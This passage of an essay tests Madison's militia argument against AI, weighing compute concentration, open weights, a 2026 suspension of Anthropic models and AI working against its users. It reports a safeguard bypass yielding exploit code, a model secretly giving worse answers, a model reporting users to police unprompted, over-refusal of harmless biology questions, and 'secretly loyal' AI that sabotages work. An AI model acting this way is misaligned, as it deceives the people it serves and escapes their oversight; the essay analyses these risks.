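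This argument is weaker when an opponent can respond. Spotting a forged message or an intruder becomes harder as the other side's model improves, so a defender with an older model may fail at a task it could manage six months earlier. An open-weight model can still help. The Next Web reports that when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

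Delangue's argument applies to flaws that stay fixed once repaired, while Papadatos's applies to attacks that keep changing. Hugging Face is an AI company with expert staff, so its experience is weak evidence of how a hospital would manage with the same model. A task that seems stable may also change. If officials began using a frontier model to disguise payments in a budget, a newspaper's older model might no longer find them.

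## Does holding the same model give equal power?

If the lag disappeared and anyone could download the best model on the day its developer finished training it, Madison's parity premise would hold for AI about as well as it ever could. His condition about numbers might still fail. Each musket needs a person to fire it, but models need only chips, so the side with more compute can run more copies even if it has few people.

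### How much were numbers worth to Madison?

Madison thought half a million militiamen would beat 30,000 regulars, but he didn't work out how good the regulars would have to be to win. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations that can be used to calculate this.

Call the number of militiamen M and the number of regulars R. Let m be the rate at which one militiaman puts regulars out of action, and r the rate at which one regular puts militiamen out of action. If every man can see the enemy and aim at someone, each side loses men in proportion to the size of the other side:

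dR/dt = −mM and dM/dt = −rR

It follows that mM² − rR² stays constant during the fight, so the militia wins if mM² is greater than rR². This is Lanchester's square law. The size of each force is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more men.

If the men instead fire blindly into the area where they think the enemy is, a larger force is also easier to hit, and each side's losses depend on the numbers on both sides:

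dR/dt = −mMR and dM/dt = −rMR

Now mM − rR stays constant, so the militia wins if mM is greater than rR. This is the linear law, under which a side's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. The same law applies when the terrain makes men fight one against one while the extra men wait their turn.

Madison's militia outnumbered his army by 16.7 to one. For the army to match it, each regular would have to be about 17 times as effective as a militiaman under the linear law, or about 278 times (16.7 squared) under the square law. No training could make a man with a musket worth 278 others, and 17 seems out of reach too, so Madison's confidence makes sense under either law. It makes less sense for later armies. In 1945, there were about two potential militiamen for each American in uniform, so a soldier would have needed to be only about twice as effective under the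 linear law, or four times under the square law.

The equations also give some hard-to-believe results. If militiamen and regulars were equally good, the square law implies that the militia would destroy the whole army while losing only about 900 men. Lanchester assumed that everyone is present, nobody runs away, and a force never gets too crowded for all its men to fire. At Bladensburg the militia ran away, and most men on the country's militia rolls were not there.

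The historical evidence for the square law is weak. Lanchester believed that modern weapons had made concentrating a force much more valuable. If so, numbers would affect losses differently in recent battles than in older ones. The Dupuy Institute, which analyses data from past battles, found no significant difference between combat in 1600–1900 and in 1904–1991.

It also matters who can see whom. In 1962 the American analyst Seymour Deitchman combined the two laws to describe an ambush, in which hidden fighters aim at visible ones, who can only fire back blindly. If hiding makes each of ten fighters a thousand times as effective as an opponent, the ten can beat a hundred and lose only five. Armies faced a similar problem in the insurgencies Lyall and Wilson studied, where they struggled to tell rebels from everyone else. With AI, the standing power may be the hidden side, because it knows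 what its unreleased models can do and the public doesn't.

Lanchester's laws are therefore more useful for stating Madison's premise exactly than for predicting who would win. The weaker side can rely on numbers only if it outnumbers the other side by enough to make up for any difference in quality and can use most of its force at once.

### Compute instead of people

Madison's ceiling of one soldier per hundred people has no counterpart in AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that one company, OpenAI, used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Hamilton expected an army to grow only as fast as the country's population and wealth. OpenAI's fleet of AI chips grew about seventeenfold in two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while the population of the United States hardly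 changed. Money, electricity and the supply of chips limit the size of such a fleet, but the number of people willing to serve does not.

Epoch AI compares fleets made of different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. The conversion divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision kind that AI models often use, by the speed of an Nvidia H100 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026). One of Google's latest chips, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

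The same method works for a gaming computer. The RTX 5090, the best card in NVIDIA's current gaming range, has a peak speed of 838 trillion 8-bit operations a second. NVIDIA's comparison of the H100 with a newer data-centre chip implies that an H100 performs about 2,000 trillion. An RTX 5090 therefore equals about 0.42 of an H100, and the cheaper RTX 5070 about 0.12. These figures favour the gaming cards, because both run at half the speed when they keep their running totals at higher precision.

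If each of Madison's half a million citizens had an RTX 5090, they would have about 210,000 H100-equivalents between them. The table compares this with Epoch AI's central estimates for five American developers.

| Fleet | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Compared with 500,000 RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 RTX 5070s | 62,000 | 0.3 times |
| 500,000 RTX 5090s | 210,000 | 1 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 2.9 times |
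| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 4.8 times |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 5.7 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 7.6 times |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 8.3 times |
| All five developers | 6,127,000 | 29 times |

Madison's odds are reversed, because half a million well-equipped citizens would have about an eighth of OpenAI's compute and 3 percent of the five developers' combined. If Lanchester's laws applied, the citizens would need to use each chip 8 times as effectively as OpenAI to break even under the linear law, and 69 times under the square law. The estimates are uncertain, but not by enough to put the citizens ahead. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for OpenAI runs from about 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

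AI systems don't wear each other down as armies do, so the break-even figures only illustrate the size of the gap. But Lanchester's point about concentration still applies. An attacker looking for a way into a computer can direct many copies of a model at one target. Madison's militiamen could also gather to fight in one place, but each citizen's card might protect only its owner. If OpenAI aimed one percent of its fleet at one household, it would have about 40,000 times the household's compute.

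The gap has probably grown since these estimates. In its May newsletter, Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were each likely to roughly quadruple their compute during 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than nine times the compute of the half million cards.

### What if everyone joined?

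Madison counted on a militia of half a million, about one in six Americans. The same share today would be nearly 57 million people. If each of them had an RTX 5070, together they would have about 7 million H100-equivalents of computing power, slightly more than the five developers had at the end of 2025.

This is the best case for an AI militia, and in it people could in principle have the advantage in numbers. Most Americans don't own a card like this, but the country could buy one for each of these 57 million people. It would have to keep buying them, because the developers' fleets are growing several times faster than people replace their home computers.

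But H100-equivalents measure only how fast chips can do arithmetic. They aren't a fair basis for comparison for the largest models, because 57 million scattered cards can't do the same work on those models as 7 million H100s in data centres.

### Why a downloaded model may not run at home

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights ten days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and Moonshot called it the first open model of that size. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) treats the pause as a sign of China's wider difficulty in getting AI chips. Moonshot had the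 weights, the engineers and a data-centre business, but it still couldn't run enough copies of the model to meet demand.

A household would struggle to run even one copy. AMD (2026), a chip maker that published instructions for running Kimi K3, calculated that the model's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Holding them would take at least 49 RTX 5090 graphics cards, which have 32 gigabytes of memory each, or 131 RTX 5070s, which have 12. Running the model would require additional memory.

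Kimi K3's design reduces the arithmetic it needs but not the memory. The model consists mostly of 896 "experts", or separate blocks of weights, and uses only 16 of them to produce each token (a word or part of a word). About 103 billion parameters are therefore active at a time. But the next token may need different experts, so AMD says all of them must stay in memory. AMD ran the model on eight data-centre chips, each with nine times the memory of an RTX 5090, but made no claims about speed. Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 chips with fast connections between them.

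By a rough calculation, a home card such as the RTX 5090 would leave more than 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity unused when running Kimi K3 for one user, even if its memory were large enough to hold the model. Kimi K3 needs about 206 billion operations per token, or about two for each active parameter. At its peak speed, the card could do the arithmetic for about 4,000 tokens a second. But for each token it would first have to read the active weights from memory, about 58 gigabytes. It can read 1,792 gigabytes a second, so it would produce only about 31 tokens a second.

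A data centre avoids much of this waste by handling many people's requests together. It reads a block of weights once and uses it for many tokens, so a chip there does far more useful work than the same chip serving one person. Forty-nine neighbours could split a copy of Kimi K3 across their cards, but the cards would have to exchange data over the internet for every token, and home connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre.

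In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that begins to account for these differences by comparing chips on their memory and their connections to one another as well as their arithmetic. Using the index, it found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6 times. H100-equivalents therefore understate how quickly the large fleets are becoming more useful.

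Some hobbyists have looked for a way round the memory limit. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposes using a second-hand server with a large amount of ordinary memory and a graphics card instead of a cluster costing more than $100,000. That type of server can read at most about 410 gigabytes a second from its ordinary memory, which would allow about seven tokens a second, and probably fewer in practice. That could still be enough for a patient journalist asking private questions about a leaked document, but not for running a hundred agents overnight.

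The more practical way to use a model this large is to rent compute from a company that hosts it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets Moonshot use capacity "that other people have invested in and built up". Customers also benefit because they can choose among hosts instead of depending on Moonshot. But they are using somebody else's computers, which is closer to hosted access than to a musket kept at home.

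### What one graphics card can do

Smaller models do run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost less than $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, LG released a 32-billion-parameter version of EXAONE 4.0 that scored 74 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent seven months earlier, and GPT-5, released a few weeks after EXAONE, scored 85 percent.

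Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Its data are also old by AI standards, ending in August 2025, before open-weight models approached three trillion parameters. It has not published a newer estimate for home hardware.

A more recent forecast is less favourable to home users. At an engineering conference, Osman (2026) predicted in *The Desktop Frontier* that a single RTX 5090 could run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. If both are right, a home user would be about two years behind the frontier in that skill. This suggests that the gap between the best model people can download and the best model they can run at home is widening, but the forecast is one practitioner's guess about one level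 of capability and doesn't overturn Epoch AI's measurements.

For a fixed task, a small model on a single graphics card may still be enough. Compute matters more when extra copies or longer runs improve the results. A government that wants to read everyone's messages needs many copies, while a reporter who wants to know whether one contract was corrupt may need only one. Individuals can therefore run some useful checks themselves, but they can't match a standing power at anything it can improve by adding compute.

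### Zuckerberg's argument from 2024

In July 2024, when Meta was the leading American publisher of open-weight models, Mark Zuckerberg defended releasing them in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. One worry was that criminals and hostile states would use the models. Zuckerberg argued that wide release was safer because, if everyone had similar models, governments and institutions with more compute could check bad actors that had less.

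In Madison's militia argument, the small actors are the good ones, and they must be able to check the large one. If the side with more compute wins when both sides have the same model, a government can stop a criminal gang that has downloaded it, but it can also stop a union, a newspaper or a rebellious town.

Both arguments can be right if no single large actor has as much compute as everyone else combined. A government could then overpower any one gang, while the whole country could overpower the government. In Madison's America, 30,000 regulars could have crushed any single village, but the citizens together had more force than the army. With AI, almost all the compute outside any one developer belongs to other large organisations, so an alliance against that developer would consist mostly of companies.

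Zuckerberg's version also requires the large actors to behave well, or at least better than those they are checking. Meta was one of the large actors, and Epoch AI estimates that it owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In his letter, Zuckerberg gave a reason to expect that Meta and governments could restrain criminals, but he didn't explain how people with less compute could restrain Meta or a government.

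The letter probably also overstated what compute can do. Once Ament and colleagues had finished the preparation, their attacks on Firefox needed very little compute, and a large defender can't make every user install a fix. Both facts weaken Zuckerberg's reassurance about criminals, but neither gives ordinary people much power over a state.

### Who has the rest of the compute?

The comparison so far, between developers and households, makes compute look more concentrated than it is. The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers' 6.1 million made up 38 percent. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the five had slightly over half.

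Companies use much of the rest for other things, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Some of it runs open-weight models for paying customers, including businesses that want to avoid the leading developers. This compute gives the public far more capacity than home graphics cards do.

Owning chips also gives a company a different kind of power from using them. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Unlike the army in Madison's argument, a developer that tried to dominate everyone else would depend on machines that their owners could switch off.

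Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies that rent out compute also have business interests tied to the developers they might need to restrain. Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it, and SpaceX, which trains its own models, agreed in 2026 to rent one of its largest data centres to Anthropic.

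Madison's condition about numbers may therefore still hold against a single developer if compute is counted instead of people. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working compute, so everyone else together had six to nine times as much. That advantage is large enough to matter if the others act together and can run models nearly as good. The opposition would consist of rival developers, cloud companies and governments, none of which needs the public to have access to AI.

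The condition is harder to meet against the American government. The five big owners and the five developers are all American companies. If the government could order or persuade them to cooperate, it could use most of the world's AI compute. Other governments have far less compute. They might help check the United States from outside, but people in a country with few chips have little reason to think that open weights would give them an advantage over their own rulers, who can still buy more compute than any household.

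### Does serving customers tie up the fleet?

Developers use much of their compute to answer customers, so they can't devote all of it to domination unless they stop serving those customers. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and half to run models for users. If the split was the same at the end of the year, about 870,000 H100-equivalents served around a billion users, or one for every 1,150 people.

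This makes hosted access look like a good arrangement for the public. Someone with an RTX 5090 has nearly 500 times the average OpenAI user's share of compute, but can't run OpenAI's best models on it. Sharing works because most people use the service for only a short time each day and a data centre can combine their requests. In normal times, about half of OpenAI's fleet was already serving the public.

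OpenAI still controls that half, and in a conflict it could use the chips for its own purposes. This would cost it most of its revenue, and up to a billion people would notice that the service had slowed down or stopped. That would be a much clearer warning than the secret development of a model. But OpenAI wouldn't need those chips to outmatch the citizens with graphics cards, because the research half alone had four times their compute.

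A state has less reason to worry about the interruption, since it doesn't depend on subscription revenue. If it controlled a developer's chips, it could take only the share it needed and keep ordinary customers online. Taking a tenth of OpenAI's chips would give the state about 174,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing power as half a million RTX 5090s, and users might notice only slower answers.

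### Does cheaper AI even things out?

The price of using AI has been falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study by MIT researchers and colleagues, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling about 5- to 10-fold a year. Better chips, more efficient models and competition between providers contributed. At the lower rate, a task that cost a newspaper $1,000 would cost $40 two years later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes a similarly steep decline between 2023 and 2025, though the rate varied across tasks.

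This is good evidence that wide access is becoming more useful, particularly for tasks that need only a fixed level of ability. But cheaper inference (running a trained model) doesn't by itself change the balance between two sides. If the cost of running a copy halves, OpenAI and the newspaper can each run twice as many copies for the same money, so the ratio between them stays the same.

The MIT study also found that much of AI's recent progress has required more expensive models. The best results can become more expensive to produce while last year's become cheap. Citizens on a small budget get more than they did before, but a standing power with a large budget can still buy better results.

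Supply may not keep up with demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the number of tokens the world can produce was growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, while demand was growing by a factor of about 10. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in the first part of 2026. When capacity is short, providers tend to sell it to whoever pays the most, so a tenants' union is unlikely to get it if a bank wants it too.

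The frontier developers' share of the world's compute is also rising. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of it at the end of 2025. If the two companies started with 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent within five. Epoch AI offered this calculation as an illustration, not a forecast, and the two companies may run short of money or chips well before then. But the current trend is away from the wide distribution that the militia argument depends on.

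### Running a model and improving it

A militiaman in 1788 didn't need to invent a better musket to keep up, but a downloaded model stays the same while developers work on its successor.

The owner of a copy can remove the model's refusals or teach it the vocabulary of tenancy law with far less compute than it took to train the model. Making a substantially better model is much more expensive, and the final training run is only part of the expense. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. The published weights contain the results of experiments that succeeded, but the owner of a copy can't learn from them which experiments failed or what else the developer has learned and plans to use next time.

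Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs as large as the one that produced GPT-4 in 2023, at the same time. On arithmetic alone, the citizens' half a million cards, equivalent to 210,000 H100s, could manage several. But chips must exchange enormous amounts of data during training, so scattered home computers are poorly suited to it, and a GPT-4 today would be several generations out of date.

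Using AI for research makes the difference in compute more important. Moonshot says that an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's work on speeding up its low-level chip code late in the model's development. Anyone who has the weights can use the finished model for similar work, but a developer can assign thousands of copies to it, which is why Ho thought research by AI could widen the gap. If two sides start with the same model but have very different amounts of compute, their models will not stay equally good for long. The parity premise therefore depends partly on the condition about numbers, whereas the two were separate in Madison's argument.

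People who rely on open-weight models need some organisation with a large fleet of chips to keep making new models, and the Chinese companies that now make most of them are short of chips. Chan told Krywko that export controls have limited the Chinese laboratories' compute and that "they talk about it all the time". Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Moonshot may well keep publishing good models, since it estimates that Kimi K3's design and training methods made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into ability. But American developers can look for such improvements too, and they have more chips to use them on.

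## Can public access be withdrawn or corrupted?

Madison's militiamen kept their muskets at home, so a government that wanted to disarm them had to send someone to every house. Most people who use capable AI run it on someone else's computers. In June 2026, a letter from the US government led one developer to withdraw its best public model from all customers in a single evening.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

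Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests they classify as dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing to use in defending software.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter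 to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. It complained that the government was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its other models stayed available.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks compared what the researchers had unlocked to a working cyber weapon, and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)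 reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result. If it is right, the order kept very little from attackers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the order also weakened the cyber defences of American allies who had been using the models.

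On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He withdrew the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July after being unavailable for nearly three weeks.

Fable 5 came back with an extra classifier. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stopped harmless coding requests more often and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and only until 7 July, after which they would have to pay by use. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) points out that this restriction was Anthropic's own decision. Anthropic had warned at launch that it might start charging by use in late June.

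After customers objected, Anthropic extended the deadline to 12 July, and from 20 July it kept Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credits competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps, to a lesser extent, Kimi K3. If so, customers' ability to leave restrained Anthropic, though OpenAI's closed model probably did more than the open-weight Kimi K3.

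Anthropic also promised to give government officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, show them its reports on misuse before publishing them, and supply staff and compute for joint research. Government testing before release may well make models safer. But Hamilton wanted the people to be able to use one power against another, and by the end of June Anthropic was working more closely with the government than before, even though it had publicly disputed the order and was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

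### How much does the episode prove?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, privately tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Three of the department's published opinions held that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same objection to Fable 5. Users who send it a question get an answer but never see the weights, so it is hard to say what Anthropic has exported. Rozenshtein thinks the government's authority was at least plausible, but calls the letter "standardless".

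A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. Until then, the controls had taken effect despite their doubtful legal basis, because Anthropic obeyed within hours. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters, unlike licences, don't need sign-off from other departments. S&P Global (2026) also reports his warning that companies that don't take part in the government's voluntary review of new models now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the ...".

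So hosted access can end quickly, without a hearing, even for people the order isn't about. That is a serious defect in a check on the state, but the episode is weaker evidence about a struggle between a government and its own citizens, because the government was worried about foreign hackers and gave way in less than three weeks. Rozenshtein suggests it gave way partly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. The government's dependence on the industry's success probably helped users more than anything they could do themselves.

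Most users also lost rather little. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put Fable 5 four points ahead of Opus 4.8 on a general index of ability. A newspaper using Fable 5 to read contracts on 12 June could have switched to Opus 4.8 or a rival company's model the same night.

It could switch because Lutnick had named only two models. A government that wanted to disarm its opponents would name every good model, and there are so few leading American developers that one official could write to them all in an afternoon. But everyone who used AI would notice. A shrewder ruler would instead order the providers to close the accounts of particular newspapers, unions and campaign groups, and forbid them to explain why. The public would then get much less warning than it got in June.

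A developer can close accounts too, and it needs no legal theory to do so because customers have agreed to its terms. Lost business limits how many people it can cut off, but losing one troublesome reporter would barely reduce its revenue.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A letter to Anthropic could not have removed a model from a computer that Anthropic doesn't control. American export rules also generally exempt software that is already in wide circulation, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. If the newspaper had been running an open-weight model on its own server, it would still have had the model on 13 June and afterwards.

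The protection begins only on the day the weights are published. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. The government would therefore have a stronger legal position against an American developer about to publish a model's weights than it had against Anthropic for letting people use a model. In November BIS formally abolished the export category that the Biden administration had created for weights, so it has no standing rule against publishing them, though it could still act against a developer by letter.

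Most organisations would also have to rent the hardware for a model the size of Kimi K3. A government can write to hosting companies as easily as it wrote to Anthropic. Someone whose host drops the model can take the weights to another host, perhaps in another country, or make do with a smaller model at home. Open weights are therefore much harder to withdraw than hosted access to a closed model, though easier to withdraw than a musket kept at home.

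### Who will make the next one?

People who rely on open weights need somebody to keep publishing better ones. For now they depend mostly on Chinese companies, and the United States has been making those companies' work harder in two ways.

One example is a US rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese developers had got round earlier export controls by renting American chips in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to evade the limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries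 under a US arms embargo. Data centres already providing this much compute have 90 days to get a licence.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 of them. That many H100s would make about eleven of the 64-chip groups that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3. The limit applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, so a Chinese company might still serve some customers from small, separate sites. But training a new frontier model takes far more chips working closely together.

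The rule doesn't stop an American company from running Kimi K3 for American customers. It may affect people elsewhere more directly, because it also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. A Brazilian firm may now need the US government's permission to buy new American chips for hosting open-weight models.

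The other measure is a campaign against distillation, which means training a model on a closed model's answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is legal and common in many countries. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents and found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated forms of it. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House told departments to share intelligence about distillation with American developers, but The Next Web describes the memorandum as a policy statement with no binding force. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that, the day before, a House committee approved a bill to list the organisations responsible for distillation and authorise sanctions on them.

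The developers themselves have probably done more. Fable 5's classifiers block requests that look like distillation, and other closed models have similar defences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who partly blame such defences for the delay to GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had planned to release in November. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, reportedly expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

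A longer interval between releases matters even if each new model is as good as before on its first day. If a company publishes every six months, its latest model is three months old on average and six months old just before the next release. Publishing once a year would double those ages, leaving people who relied on Moonshot alone another three months behind on average and six at worst. Other companies' releases would make up some of this delay, unless the same restrictions slowed them all down.

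Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could trail their competitors by up to nine months. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is more pessimistic. These forecasts were made within days of a new rule, and the reports about Z.ai and Moonshot come from anonymous sources. Chinese developers have coped with chip controls for years. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models about three or four times its size.

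American politicians have also proposed restricting the Chinese models themselves. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, and critics pointed out that it could make downloading a model a crime. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would only keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, which would have little effect on the public. A general ban would affect hosting companies first, since they are easy to find and have a lot to lose. The public would then depend on American open-weight models, which are further behind, and the government can stop the makers of those models before they publish.

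All these measures have honest reasons behind them. An American official who thinks China's army will use the chips, or that criminals will use the models, isn't trying to disarm American citizens. Martin and Mason's complaint about the militia clauses still applies. They only needed to show that Congress could neglect the militia, whether or not it meant to, and that nobody else would be able to repair the damage.

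### A right to compute

Some Americans want the law to protect private AI as the Second Amendment protects guns. Montana's governor signed the first such law, the Right to Compute Act, in April 2025. It lets the state government restrict private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. American courts apply a similar test to laws that burden fundamental rights, and governments often fail it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators, has promoted a version for other states.

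Patrick Henry would have approved of the law's stating the right explicitly, but it protects Montanans mainly from their own state government. It would help if the state tried to confiscate a server or ban open-weight models. It would not have helped anyone on 12 June, because a state can't override federal export law. It restrains only governments, so Anthropic or a hosting company can still drop a customer. It also doesn't require anyone to develop new models or sell chips.

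The law also protects the owner of a giant data centre as much as the owner of a gaming computer. This protection may help the public, since a data centre can host open-weight models for thousands of organisations, but it may equally help a developer that wants to be a standing power.

### AI that works for somebody else

A musket fires wherever its owner points it, but most people get their AI from a large company or from a developer subject to a foreign government. That AI may refuse their requests, report them or mislead them.

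Refusal is the mildest of these because the user can see it. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless, and after its return some users complained that it would not answer basic biology questions.

Informing on users is less visible. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can find people who get round its safeguards. This is a reasonable precaution against hackers, but a month of a campaign group's plans may be on the provider's computers when an official asks for them. A model can also inform on users without being asked to. Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4, when testers gave it email access and told it to take initiative, sometimes wrote to the police or the press about users who appeared to be doing something seriously wrong. If a tyrant made organising a strike a serious crime, a model that behaved this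 way might report the organisers.

The clearest case of misleading help also comes from Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the model at launch gave deliberately worse answers to people who asked for help with building advanced AI, without telling them. Anthropic had disclosed this policy in the model's system card, a long technical document, and quickly dropped the secrecy after developers protested. Fable 5 now refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user either way. But the people affected included anyone trying to build a rival to the leading developers, and a company that disclosed nothing could do the same thing for longer. This is a modern form of the disarmament by neglect that Mason warned about, since citizens would still have access to AI but not know that its help had been made worse.

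Downloading a model doesn't necessarily solve this. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model it had run on its own computers. R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 percent of the time for ordinary requests and 27 percent of the time when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't think DeepSeek had planned this, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line. But a Tibetan group using the code would be just as exposed as if the flaws were deliberate.

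### Secret loyalties

The worst case is deliberate corruption. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes AI systems with secret loyalties. Such a system appears to obey the law and its users, and passes the usual tests, but its real aim is to advance the interests of one person or a small group. The head of an AI company could have a few trusted employees train the system to be loyal in this way, or have AI systems do it, which would leave fewer people to object. Once AI does most of the work of building its successors, a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to every later model.

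Davidson and his co-authors worry mainly about governments and armies adopting AI with secret loyalties. Soldiers have sometimes refused to shoot at crowds, but secretly loyal military robots would not refuse. The AI that the public uses could have secret loyalties too. Suppose that half the country's unions, newspapers and local councils use one developer's model, which is secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive. It works very well for years. Then the chief executive makes a bid for power, and the model starts losing membership lists, advising caution and leaving flaws in the software it writes. If we counted as Madison did, we would include all those users in the militia, even though their AI was working for the person they needed to resist.

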